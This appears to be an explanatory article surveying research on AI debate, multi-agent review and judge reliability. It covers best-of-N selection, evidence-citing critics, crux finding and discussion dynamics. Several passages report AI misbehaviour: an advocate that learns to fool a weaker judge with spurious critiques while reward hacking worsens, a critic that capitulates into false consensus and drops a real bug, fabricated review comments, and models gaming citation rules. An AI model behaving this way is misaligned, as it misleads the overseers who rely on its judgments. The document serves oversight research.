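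Not every weak judge benefits from more argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gave each side three turns. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among human judges without expertise in the subject, while weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. The study compared judgments before and after a debate and did not vary its length, so it can't show how much the replies contributed. It does suggest that lacking knowledge is a different weakness from being unable to use an argument.

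### When the advocate learns to fool the judge

Training an advocate can also make the judge's verdicts less reliable. Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. In that experiment, the solver's accuracy rose during training, but the advocate learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques, and reward hacking got worse.

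Kenton and colleagues think the difference comes from how capable the model and judge were at the start. The model that Wells and colleagues trained, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, could already solve most of the problems, and its judge could already grade most of the answers. Kenton and colleagues believe this is why Wells and colleagues artificially handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. No experiment has tested this explanation. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues' own advocate also came to dominate the game until they limited the length of its critiques.

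Answers can improve while verdicts get worse, because a solver can still gain by being right if the judge rejects wrong answers even more often than right ones. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they prompted both the solver and the advocate to mislead the weakened judge. The judge performed worse than in ordinary debate, but the solver reached roughly the same peak accuracy.

### Choosing the best of many answers

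Because training runs are expensive, the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a cheaper substitute, *best-of-N selection*, in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026). This method samples N answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. It doesn't change the model's weights, but like training, it favors answers the judge scores highly.

In this invented example, a model writes three solutions to a problem. The scores are the judge's estimates of the probability that each is correct.

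| Solution | Correct? | Solution alone | With a critique | With a critique and a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| B | Yes | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| C | No | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The judge prefers A when it sees only the solutions, because A is polished but wrong. The critiques then identify a real bug in A and raise a false objection to B, so both scores fall and A still wins. The replies put B ahead, because B's reply can partly answer the objection but A's can't answer the bug.

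If a score above 0.5 counts as acceptance, the judge rejects all three solutions before and after the replies, so an experiment that counted verdicts would find no effect. But the selected answer changes from wrong to right. Arcadia Alignment makes the same general point, that the solver's accuracy can rise even if the judge's does not, as long as the scores are informative on average.

The experiment worked on a much larger scale. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500 per question. Given such a pool, the effect of selection follows from a formula. If a solution ranks $r$ from the bottom among $N$, and the system draws $n$ solutions with replacement and keeps the best, the probability of choosing that solution is

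$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions and 10 draws, the solution the judge rates highest wins about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. One of its top five wins about 65% of the time. If the judge systematically favors some kind of wrong answer, this is enough pressure to reveal it.

### What the replies did

Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions. Ten were competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and the rest were puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and theorems to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. To leave room for improvement, the group chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 got right more than 5% but no more than 60% of the time. In the main experiment, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters judged each case with a single word, and the score came from the probability it gave to "yes".

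Without an advocate, choosing answers by a weak judge's scores led to worse answers on LiveCodeBench, even as the judge grew more confident in them, but raised accuracy by about 20 points on ARC-AGI. Adding a critique generally raised accuracy. Adding a reply then raised it further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI but lowered it on Lean, where the judge's approval of the solver's answers rose sharply.

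Longer exchanges use more computation, so the group also gave the solver enough extra thinking tokens to match the longest critique and reply. The exchange still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI, but the extra thinking did better on Lean.

The Lean result is a warning about replies that sound technical. The judge couldn't run the proofs, so it had to decide by reading whether each one would pass the checker. The solver was instructed not to concede, so it had to defend even broken proofs. Perhaps these defenses were too convincing for the judge, though the cause isn't established. In practice, there is little reason to argue over a Lean proof, since running the checker settles the matter.

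The same pattern appeared with several other debaters and judges. It also appeared in a second set of 30 questions, which the group picked at random from those Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly only some of the time. In that set, the reply helped even more on ARC-AGI. These samples are very small, and the group warns against drawing broad conclusions from them.

According to a follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post, sampling many critiques and replies can help by finding the strongest ones or by averaging out noise in the judge's scores. Averaging had a large effect, while picking the strongest arguments had almost none, except on LiveCodeBench when the solver could reply. With 50 critiques and 20 replies to each, a solution's score can draw on 1,000 exchanges, while the score without an advocate came from a single judgment. Some of the apparent benefit of debate may therefore come from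 asking the judge many times, so we shouldn't expect the same gain from a review system that uses one critique and one reply.

### Does the advocate need training too?

Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from selecting stronger critiques and replies, since ordinary ones from a prompted model did about as well. Kenton and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that the advocate has to train alongside the solver, because using a fixed advocate in preliminary runs gave no better results than using none.

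Both could be right, because choosing the best of ten answers applies much weaker pressure than a long training run, which gives a solver time to learn what a fixed advocate misses. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this possibility and notes that its estimates become too noisy to detect small benefits when it selects strongly for good critiques.

One of its LiveCodeBench transcripts shows that even a winning critique can be rough. The problem asks for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network made of equal arms around a center. The submitted program used a wrong formula. A weak critique used the case of two arms of length one, where the program outputs 6. Its own calculation also gave 6, and it failed to persuade the judge. A strong critique used the same case, but its calculation gave 4. It called the program broken and brought the judge's score down to zero.

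The correct value is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first end and four more on average to reach the other. Both critiques got the arithmetic wrong, but the strong one happened to reach the right verdict. If the solver had been allowed to concede, it could have checked the calculation, corrected the number, and still admitted that the program was broken.

### Why untrained models showed no benefit

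The null result from Elasky and colleagues doesn't conflict with these findings, because they measured how often the judge graded a given answer correctly, while Kenton and colleagues and Arcadia Alignment measured how often the trained or selected answer was right. That rate can improve even when few verdicts change. Elasky and colleagues also let both sides speak twice more, whereas the other two experiments let only the solver reply.

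Training can't be the whole explanation, since Arcadia Alignment's models had no training in debate either, and two of its three task types closely resemble those of Elasky and colleagues. The judge's weakness also doesn't fully explain the difference. Kenton and colleagues saw a benefit from the reply only after they took away the judge's reasoning. But when Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason on LiveCodeBench and averaged eight verdicts, the judge mainly got better at selecting from solutions alone, and the later turns still helped. Even with reasoning, that judge was much weaker than the debaters, so the size of the gap in ability may matter more than whether the judge can reason before answering. Neither experiment varied the gap and the reasoning separately.

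A simpler difference is how often the advocate attacks correct work. Elasky and colleagues let it agree, and on the pairings where debate helped, it objected in fewer than a third of cases and was usually right. Arcadia Alignment forbade its advocate to concede. Kenton and colleagues' main prompt told the advocate to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded it more when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. In the latter two experiments, the advocate raised many false objections to correct answers, so there was more for a reply to fix. If that is why replies helped, letting the advocate agree might provide much of the same benefit using fewer resources. Repeating Arcadia Alignment's selection experiment with such an advocate would test this directly.

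## Which disagreements deserve a second exchange?

If an advocate is allowed to agree with the other side, fewer cases stay in dispute, but a review system still has to decide which of the disputed cases get another reply. One simple rule is to allow a reply only when it can add checkable evidence. When the two sides differ over taste, values or a vague risk, another reply only gives the judge more advocacy.

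A model of the judge by Chen, Niu and colleagues, in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2026), helps to explain why. Let $Y=1$ if the finding is right and $Y=0$ if it is mistaken, and let $X_0$ be what the judge has already read. A message $m$ should then change the judge's log-odds that the finding is right by

$$\log\frac{P(m\mid Y=1,X_0)}{P(m\mid Y=0,X_0)}.$$

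If the reviewer is equally likely to write a reply whether its finding is correct or mistaken, the reply should not change the judge's probability that the finding is correct. Suppose the judge starts at 50%, and the reviewer writes a confident but unsupported reply for 95% of its correct findings and 90% of its mistaken ones. That reply should raise the probability to about 51%. If the reviewer can instead quote an unguarded call for 60% of its correct findings and 3% of its mistaken ones, the quotation should raise the probability from 50% to about 95%.

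These numbers are invented, and the second pair assumes that the judge opens the file. A model can make up a quotation as easily as it can write a confident sentence, so an unchecked quotation is little better evidence than a confident sentence.

The experiments that varied the number of rounds only loosely support the rule. A second round made essay grading worse, where the judge has nothing to test, but replies also helped little with Elasky and colleagues' programs and puzzles, which have definite answers. None of these experiments separated the disputes the judge could check from those it couldn't.

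### A critic that has to cite code

Qiu and Gill adopted a version of this rule after their own system failed. In Adversarial Review, the main agent doesn't change its code during the inner loop. Instead, a fresh critic tells the reviewer which flagged bugs aren't real and which real bugs the review missed. The reviewer revises the review until the two agree or reach a limit of five rounds. In the outer loop, the main agent edits the code and submits the new version for another review. The system accepts the code if the reviewer and the critic immediately agree that it has no flaws.

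On 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Adversarial Review solved 87%. The main agent solved 77%, both alone and with a single reviewer. MARS, in which three reviewers work independently and another model combines their reviews, solved 82%. (The paper's text also gives 85% for MARS, but 82% appears in its results table and fits the gaps it reports.) On the 57 problems tagged as hard, Adversarial Review solved 43 and MARS solved 39.

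These results can't show that the exchange between reviewer and critic made the difference, because the number of revisions allowed also differed. The main agent revised its code once after a single review and at most twice under MARS, but it could keep revising under Adversarial Review.

The same system, Adversarial Review, did worst of four on SWE-PRBench, where models review real pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Another model then compares their comments with human reviewers' comments. Adversarial Review had an F1 score of 0.457, while a single reviewer, two independent reviewers and MARS all scored about 0.50.

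In one case, the reviewer approved a change, and the critic objected, naming a bug that Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer answered with a general argument about the file and cited no code. The critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. MARS, whose reviewers never talk to one another, caught it.

This is false consensus caused by *capitulation*, in which a model gives up a correct position merely because it was contradicted. Anyone who read only the final review would have thought that two models had independently found the change safe.

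In another case, the reviewer listed one real bug and two or three hedged concerns. The critic accepted them all and added a speculative bug of its own. The judging model marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

Qiu and Gill then rewrote the prompts to make the critic choose one of three verdicts, each of which determines how the reviewer responds.

| The critic's verdict | What the critic supplies | What the reviewer must do |
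|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Nothing further | Keep every flagged bug |
| Disagreement with evidence | Code that contradicts a flagged bug | Revise the flag or drop it |
| Concern | A doubt that it can't support with code | Cite code that confirms the bug and keep the flag, or cite code that refutes it and drop the flag |

With the same agents and the new prompts, F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533 on 100 pull requests, the highest score in the comparison.

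### How much the repair proves

Qiu and Gill wrote the new rule after studying failures on the benchmark they later used to test it. They report no test on new pull requests, so some of the gain may come from fitting the prompts to that benchmark. The rule's lead over two independent reviewers is also only 0.030.

Besides changing the critic's verdicts, the new prompts told the reviewer not to drop or merge findings once the critic agreed, and to add any missed bug the critic raised, whatever verdict came with it. The last instruction best fits the case of the lost bug, where the critic pointed out something the review had missed, and it doesn't require the critic to cite anything. A run with these instructions but without the three verdicts would show how much the demand for evidence contributed.

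The measure is also rough. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, notes that human reviews aren't exhaustive, so a correct comment that no human made counts only as "plausible". A higher F1 therefore means the reviews looked more like human ones, which isn't quite the same as being more accurate. To validate the judging model, Kumar blindly scored 30 of the comments it had labeled, using the same rules, and agreed with it on 25. A second model's labels matched the first's on 79% of 127 comments.

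The rule also has a practical limit, because the prompts ask for code visible in the listing of changes. In the averaging example, the export job is in another file, so the reviewer couldn't have cited it. Kumar sorted the benchmark's 350 pull requests by where the evidence for an issue lay. The evidence was in the changed lines for 66%, elsewhere in the same file for 21%, and in files that depend on the changed ones for 12%.

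Adding more of the codebase to the prompt may not solve this. All eight models that Kumar tested scored lower when the prompt included surrounding code and test outlines. Letting the reviewer fetch the one line it needs looks more promising, though Kumar didn't test that.

In a larger test, Qiu and Gill ran Adversarial Review with the original prompts on 500 GitHub issues. It fixed 75.2% of them, compared with 71.6% for the same coding agent alone, and used about 4.5 times as many tokens. Two cases from this test show how a specific objection differs from a vague one.

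One issue concerned a plotting library that lost its settings for hidden labels whenever a user cleared a chart. The reviewer wanted to restore the settings afterward. The critic pointed out that the fault was in the function that erased them. The reviewer agreed immediately, so they didn't need a second exchange, and the resulting patch passed the tests.

The other issue asked for one new option in a tool that writes tables. The reviewer wondered what would happen if a user called a separate reading function, and the critic didn't challenge the concern. The main agent made changes nobody had asked for, and its patch failed the tests. If the critic had demanded an example of an input that caused a failure, the concern might have gone no further.

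### Checking the claim instead of the argument

Two long arguments may differ in many places, but only some of those differences affect the verdict. In *Beyond Answer Voting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for the differences that matter to the verdict. It takes three solutions to the same question, breaks each into quoted claims, and records which claims depend on which. It then finds claims in different solutions that contradict each other.

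A larger model checks up to three of these conflicts without seeing the candidate answers or the result of a vote among them. If it refutes a claim that the winning answer depends on, and its evidence supports a different answer, the original model tries the question once more. Otherwise the vote stands.

In one word problem, 30 bees leave a hive, 15 return, another 60 leave, and then all the bees still outside return. The three solutions gave 90, 15 and 75 as the number that returned at the end, and the tie-breaking rule selected 90. That solution had added 30 and 60 without subtracting the 15 that had already returned. The system found this conflict, checked it, and changed the answer to 75.

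Across 4,868 questions, the procedure raised average accuracy from 72.09% to 72.74% for one small model and from 66.17% to 66.58% for another. It corrected 63 wrong answers and made 29 right answers wrong for the first model, compared with 38 and 7 for the second. The gains are small, and some of the improvement may come from the larger model that did the checking. In a separate test on 160 questions, the full system answered 118 correctly, a version without the map of claims answered 117, and plain voting answered 116.

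A more useful result for a review system is that few conflicts mattered. For the first model, the checker reached a clear verdict on 1,241 conflicts, but only 173 questions qualified for a new attempt. A checkable dispute doesn't deserve a reply if the review would reach the same verdict whichever side was right.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, apply claim-level checking to reports, spreadsheets and other long pieces of work. A model makes ten attempts at a task, and then the same model, in a separate session, compares them. Where they disagree, it looks for the check that would best separate the rival claims. In symbols, it prefers the check $\chi$ with the largest expected gain,

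$$\text{Gain}(\chi)=\mathbb{E}\big[H(b)-H(b\mid e)\big],$$

where $b$ is its current belief about the correct value, $H$ measures the uncertainty in that belief, and $e$ is the evidence the check returns. The model estimates this by judgment and doesn't calculate it.

In the averaging function example, if the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the export job can pass an empty list, its uncertainty is one bit. Rereading the guard on the order-history page, or reading a reply that restates it, leaves that uncertainty unchanged, so the gain is zero. Opening the query that selects customers for the export job would settle the question, so the gain is one bit.

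Voting is a poor substitute for such checks. On APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, law and consulting, at least one of the ten attempts had the correct value for 74% of the disputed claims, but the most common value was correct for only 47%.

When Zhang and colleagues used their checks to choose the best attempt, the average score over five benchmarks rose from 47.2 to 51.6 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 49.6 to 53.7 with Claude Opus 4.8. A verifier with the same tools but without their procedure raised scores about half as much. On APEX-Agents with Opus, the gain was 6.1 points on tasks where the attempts gave different answers and 0.6 points where they all gave the same answer.

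The models in this system do not exchange arguments with each other. If the judge in a code review can itself run a check that would settle the disagreement, it should probably do that before requesting another reply.

Agreement needs some checking too. On APEX-Agents, 34% of the values that all ten attempts shared were wrong, and a rule that looks only at disagreements would miss them. Zhang and colleagues use a separate *challenger*, which looks for ways a shared claim could be wrong and tests them. It never refuted a claim that every attempt had right, but it missed some shared errors. In about 70% of those, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake came in a later step. When the reviewer and the advocate agree, this kind of spot check makes more sense than further debate.

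### What a verified quotation adds

Chen and colleagues have two different models debate whether a third model's answer contains an error, but only if the two models' first verdicts differ. Each debater defends a verdict but is instructed to look for evidence the other missed and to accept the other's correct points. Software marks every quotation in the debate that matches the source word for word, and the judge's prompt warns against trusting unmarked quotations.

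Over ten runs on each of four model pairings, the collaborative format beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 F2 points and consensus-seeking discussion by 0.6 to 2.6 points. F2 is a variant of F1 that penalizes missed errors more heavily than false alarms. On the two pairings of similarly capable models, the collaborative format also beat the better model working alone, by 2.6 and 2.1 points.

The quotation check had almost nothing to do with this. When Chen and colleagues removed it for one pairing, the average score fell from 86.20 to 86.15. The score fell slightly on fact verification, where the evidence is in a supplied text, and rose slightly on questions that depend on general knowledge. Limiting debate to cases of disagreement seems to have mattered more. Competitive debate improved when the researchers restricted it in the same way, though it still did worse than the collaborative format.

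One likely reason is that the judge could already read the whole source. A marked quotation helps more when the judge can't see the source, as in the reading-comprehension debates or when a code reviewer quotes a file the judge doesn't have.

A match also proves only that the quoted words exist. In one logic problem, Liu and colleagues' checker started from genuine quotations but misjudged what followed from them, and the system replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Similarly, the export job may contain an unguarded call, but the reviewer may be wrong that an empty list can reach it.

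### Can a model name the crux in advance?

The *crux* of a dispute is the question whose answer could change the conclusion. If a model could name the crux at the start, the system could go straight to it and skip much of the argument. Reber, Reber and colleagues tested this in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), using forecasts of 59 college basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. Models wrote many forecasts of each event. A model then compared the forecasts in pairs and collected the factual questions on which they differed. The researchers checked whether these questions matched the cruxes a model had predicted.

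The cruxes the model predicted mostly weren't the questions that actually split the forecasts. After grouping different wordings of the same question, Reber and colleagues found that 13.4% of the groups for basketball contained both predicted and actual cruxes, compared with 39.2% when the labels were shuffled at random. For the Metaculus events, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. Before one game, the model predicted that the forecasts would split over whether free throws would be decisive, but one question they actually split over was whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match.

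Cruxes taken from a single finished forecast came closer. For basketball, the overlap was 18.8%, against 25.1% for a random shuffle, and for Metaculus it was no worse than random. But one forecast still missed many of the questions the researchers found by comparing several.

The study covers only forecasting, and it counts all differences between forecasts equally, even those that would barely change the conclusion. *CruxBench* (2026) measures importance more directly, by how much the answer to a proposed question, or crux, moves a prediction market. On 293 forecasting questions, weaker models' cruxes were no better than a random baseline, but those from higher-scoring models generally improved forecasts. Strong models may therefore be able to name useful cruxes in advance, even if they can't predict where their own arguments will diverge.

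For code review, it seems safer to wait until the first exchange ends, then ask a model where the two arguments conflict. In the averaging example, the reviewer had no particular reason to mention the export job until the advocate quoted the guard on the order-history page.

### Disputes that no check can settle

The disputes that are hardest to check may be the most important. A dispute over whether a design will be hard to maintain, or whether a feature collects too much personal data, can matter far more than one over how the code handles an empty list. A system that dropped objections lacking evidence would catch small bugs but let bad decisions through.

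When no available check could settle a disagreement, the system should skip the second exchange and escalate the dispute with a short statement from each side. The decision then goes to someone with the authority to set priorities, which the models would still lack after another exchange.

Qiu and Gill meant a concern without a citation to be a request for evidence, and they told the critic not to use it to dismiss findings. But their rule then requires the reviewer to confirm or refute the suspected bug with code, and it doesn't cover cases where no code does either. Zhang and colleagues leave such a claim open and mark it as unsettled in the record that accompanies the finished work.

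Escalation should follow a fixed rule, because judges often pick a side even when told not to. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave model judges factual claims with evidence and allowed them to answer "conflicting". The prompt described this verdict in detail, gave three examples, and forbade turning mixed evidence into a yes or no. On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, four judges still chose a side between 21% and 48% of the time, and a panel of three judges did so 19% of the time.

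When Xu asked in a fresh session whether the evidence pointed both ways, two judges answered yes for about two-thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly taken a side. The exact rates depend on the dataset's labels, which Xu couldn't confirm independently. Still, a judge that can recognize conflicting evidence and take a side anyway shouldn't be the only one deciding when to escalate.

Models can also game a fixed rule. If a citation is enough to get a reply, a model can cite an irrelevant line of code in a disagreement about taste. The system should therefore ask each side what result would change the verdict, and refuse the reply if neither can name one.

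### Sorting the disputes over the averaging function

Suppose the reviewer reports that an empty list will crash the function. The advocate could respond in several ways, which the rule treats differently.

| The advocate's response | What could settle it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The order-history page checks for empty lists | Another place that calls the function without a check | The reviewer gets a reply |
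| The export job loads only customers with an order | The query that loads them | The judge reads the query |
| The function should crash, because an empty list means the data are corrupt | A written requirement, if one exists | The reviewer may quote it; otherwise the case escalates |
| A rare crash isn't worth the extra code | No check | The case escalates |
| The finding is right | A test with an empty list | The judge rules, with occasional spot checks |

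The first response justifies a reply because the reviewer may know of a caller that the judge hasn't seen. The second needs no reply if the judge can read the query. If the judge can't, the advocate should quote it, and the reviewer should get to reply if the quotation leaves out part of the code.

A line in the specification could settle the disagreement in the third response, even though it looks like a difference of opinion. The fourth mixes a question of fact with a question of priorities. The judge can count how many empty lists reached the function last year, but can't determine from that count how many crashes the company should tolerate. The engineer who maintains the export job should get the count along with that second question.

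## Why can more rounds fail to reach agreement on the truth?

A dispute with a checkable answer can still end badly. Suppose the nightly export job can pass an empty list to the averaging function, and the reviewer and the advocate may reply to each other as often as they like. They may end up still disagreeing, agreeing that the bug is real, or agreeing that it isn't, in which case the function ships with both models' approval. This last outcome is an *agreement trap*, and a judge who sees only the final positions can't tell it from agreement on the truth.

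### Sides that may not concede

In most experiments with a judge, each side must defend an assigned answer to the end. The sides therefore can't agree, however many rounds they get, and only the judge can end the dispute.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* gives an example of a five-round debate about how to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. The question is which of five values appears as an intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 defended 3/7 and gave the full solution in its opening speech: (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o defended 6 but had no solution, which Claude pointed out in the second round. GPT-4o then spent three more rounds repeating that 6 keeps the calculation simple. The only calculation it offered, 3 × 7 + 3, leaves out one of the sevens. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had chosen 6 on its own and chose 3/7 after the debate, but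 the arithmetic it needed was already in Claude's opening speech.

At least the dispute stays visible, so the system can still escalate it. But a side that isn't allowed to concede will keep arguing whether it is right or wrong, so the judge learns nothing from its persistence.

### Why discussion can leave the average belief unchanged

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a simple model in which participants may change their minds but don't drift toward the truth. It describes group discussion among copies of one AI model, not debate before a judge.

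In the model, each agent holds a positive weight for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. The weights define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities. To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities from this distribution and then draws an answer using those probabilities. Averaged over both draws, the chance of giving an answer equals the agent's belief in it. After each round, the agent reads the others' answers and its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

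Let $A$ be an agent's weight on the correct answer and $S$ its total weight, so its belief in the truth is $p=A/S$. It reads $m$ answers, of which $C$ are correct, and its new belief is

$$p'=\frac{A+C}{S+m}.$$

The key assumption is that the agents whose answers it reads hold, on average, the same belief in the truth as it does. The expected number of correct answers is then $mp$, and since $A=pS$,

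$$\mathbb{E}[p']=\frac{pS+mp}{S+m}=p.$$

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The belief can move a long way in any one discussion, but the gains and losses average out over many discussions.

Suppose two agents each put weight 3 on the truth and 2 on an error, so each assigns the truth a probability of 0.6. Each reads its own answer and the other's.

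| Correct answers among the two | Probability | New belief in the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.36 | 5/7, or 0.71 |
| One | 0.48 | 4/7, or 0.57 |
| None | 0.16 | 3/7, or 0.43 |

On average, 1.2 of the two answers are correct, so the expected new belief is (3 + 1.2)/7 = 0.6. Early luck also tends to last. A pair that happens to start with two wrong answers leans toward the error, which makes further wrong answers more likely, and each new answer shifts the belief less as the total grows. Choi and colleagues compare this to the Pólya urn, in which each ball drawn goes back into the urn with another of the same color.

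The assumption that agents hold equal beliefs is true if they all start out the same and each reads all the others. It can fail if three agents are arranged in a line and read only their neighbors, because their beliefs soon differ. The assumption that agents only count answers is more questionable. It implies that a brilliant argument adds 1 to the count, the same as a bare assertion, and that an agent treats its own last answer as new evidence.

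In the same model, a vote can be more accurate without discussion than after it. Three independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time. If those agents have the weights above and discuss for one round before voting, the figure falls to 64.2%. Each agent is still right 60% of the time, but they have all read the same answers, so their mistakes coincide more often and the vote cancels fewer of them.

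### Accuracy by round

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on seven sets of questions. The table gives the average accuracy of the individual agents, before any vote.

| Task | One agent alone | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 54.0% | 48.8% | 49.4% |
| Grade-school math | 87.1% | 77.4% | 72.4% | 72.9% |
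| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.2% | 80.3% | 80.1% |
| Formal logic | 49.0% | 49.4% | 42.5% | 40.5% |
| Sentence completion | 78.8% | 79.0% | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Common sense | 81.5% | 82.3% | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| Choosing the more helpful or harmless text | 47.7% | 46.1% | 45.5% | 45.6% |

They describe these paths as essentially flat, which is fair for four of the tasks. But on formal logic, accuracy fell by about nine points between the first round and the fifth. On the two math tasks, most of the drop in accuracy seems to have come when the agents first read one another's answers. A martingale would predict neither decline. The data support the exact model less well than they support the claim that extra rounds don't help much.

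Final votes did not improve with more discussion either. A vote with no discussion averaged 76.9% across the seven tasks, compared with 73.8% after two rounds, 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five. The whole two-round loss came from the arithmetic task, where the score fell from 99% to 76%. On the other six tasks, the average was about the same after two rounds (73.4%) as with no discussion (73.2%).

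Comparisons like these also depend on how the software extracts the answers. On grade-school math, when every agent had to put its final answer in a fixed format, a vote scored 94.0% and two rounds of discussion scored 88.7%. With an extraction method from earlier work, the vote appeared to score 67.0% and the discussion 75.3%. Some of the early enthusiasm for discussion may have come from the software failing to read some answers.

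Agents lose accuracy when they abandon correct answers. Choi and colleagues locked an agent's answer as soon as it was right, which raised the five-round average from about 71% to 83%. Part of that gain comes from giving agents several tries, and the method is impractical because it requires knowing the correct answer. Two practical substitutes, which nudged agents toward the previous round's majority, scored 75% and 76%, better than ordinary discussion but slightly worse than voting at the start and stopping there.

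### Confidence can break the tie, if it tracks correctness

The gains and losses cancel because a wrong answer influences the other agents as much as a right one. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, change this by having each agent report its confidence from 0 to 10 and giving confident answers more weight. They prove that the expected belief in the truth then rises from round to round if the agents start out alike, all read one another's answers, and are more often right when they are more confident.

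In the two-agent example, suppose agents give right answers with full confidence, which adds 1, and wrong answers with half confidence, which adds 0.5. The expected belief then rises from 0.60 to 0.63 in one round. If the wrong answers are the confident ones, it falls to 0.57. Under the theorem, the benefit of talking therefore depends on whether agents are more confident when they are right.

Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models to report their confidence accurately and to use the confidence of others. They also trained a control version of each model to pick the best answer, without rewarding accurate confidence. When both versions started from the same kind of varied answers, the one trained on confidence did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, though mostly by a few points or less. This is decent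 evidence that confidence helps when models are trained to report and use it, but it doesn't show that asking an ordinary model how sure it is would have the same effect.

Their other change was to start with more varied answers. The system chose the five of ten candidates that differed most from one another, which raised the share of Qwen discussions containing at least one right answer from 79% to 91%. The change makes sense because agents that mostly revise by reading one another are unlikely to settle on an answer nobody has proposed.

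### A judge doesn't have to count answers

Much of this applies only loosely to a reviewer and an advocate arguing before a judge. The reviewer and advocate have different jobs, so they have no reason to start with the same belief. If they must hold their positions, their beliefs don't affect the outcome. The judge can also check the file directly.

Evidence that turns up more often for the true side moves belief toward the truth on average, which is consistent with the martingale results. In the earlier example, a checked quotation of an unguarded call raised the judge's probability that the finding was correct from 50% to 95%, because the reviewer could supply such a quotation for 60% of its correct findings but only 3% of its mistaken ones. At the same rates, a missing quotation lowers the probability to 29%. If the finding is correct, the judge's average belief in it becomes 0.6 × 95%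 + 0.4 × 29%, or about 69%. If the finding is mistaken, the judge's average belief that it is mistaken is also about 69%.

The model fits much better when the judge doesn't check anything. A judge that relies on how often a claim appears, or on how many models support it, behaves much like the agents that add 1 for every answer. So does a system with no judge, such as the code review system that dropped a real bug because of false consensus.

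### Letting the two sides settle it themselves

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tests a format in which two models, called consultants, share the goal of finding the right answer, and either may switch answers. The researchers gave pairs of consultants hard multiple-choice questions and kept the 620 on which the two disagreed and one was right.

In each turn, each consultant reads the other's latest answer and reasoning, lists every concrete conflict between the two arguments, and decides which argument is stronger on each. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. The exchange stops when the answers match, or after five turns. If both consultants switch in the same turn, they swap answers and still disagree. A weaker model then judges the exchange and may overrule an agreement it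 finds unconvincing.

The table averages the accuracy of two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, over three sets of questions. In the row for separate consultants, neither consultant saw the other's argument.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
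| Separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Collaborative exchange | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant, no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

The collaborative format clearly beat debate, but it did not consistently beat taking the stronger consultant's first answer. With GLM and Kimi, it did slightly better than Kimi alone. With GPT-4o and Claude, it did worse than Claude alone and worse than letting the judge read two arguments written separately. However, a team can follow the stronger consultant only if it knows which one that is, and it may not know on a new kind of task.

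The collaborative format still beat debate in 11 of 12 conditions when the researchers resampled the questions so that each consultant was right about half the time, which suggests that its advantage doesn't come just from letting the stronger model win. But on the hardest set, Humanity's Last Exam, exchanges between GPT-4o and Claude led to the right answer only 34 to 36% of the time. Picking between their answers at random would have scored 50%, because on every question one of the two was right.

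### How often models abandon right and wrong answers

A discussion moves toward the truth only if its participants give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. The per-turn rates below follow from the paper's counts of each kind of move.

| Consultant | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
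| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o switched almost every time, whatever its initial answer, so its switches carried almost no information. Claude switched less often but was hardly more selective. Kimi was clearly more selective, and the pair that includes Kimi gained the most from discussion. These figures can't show whether a model that changed its answer was persuaded by the argument or merely yielded to it.

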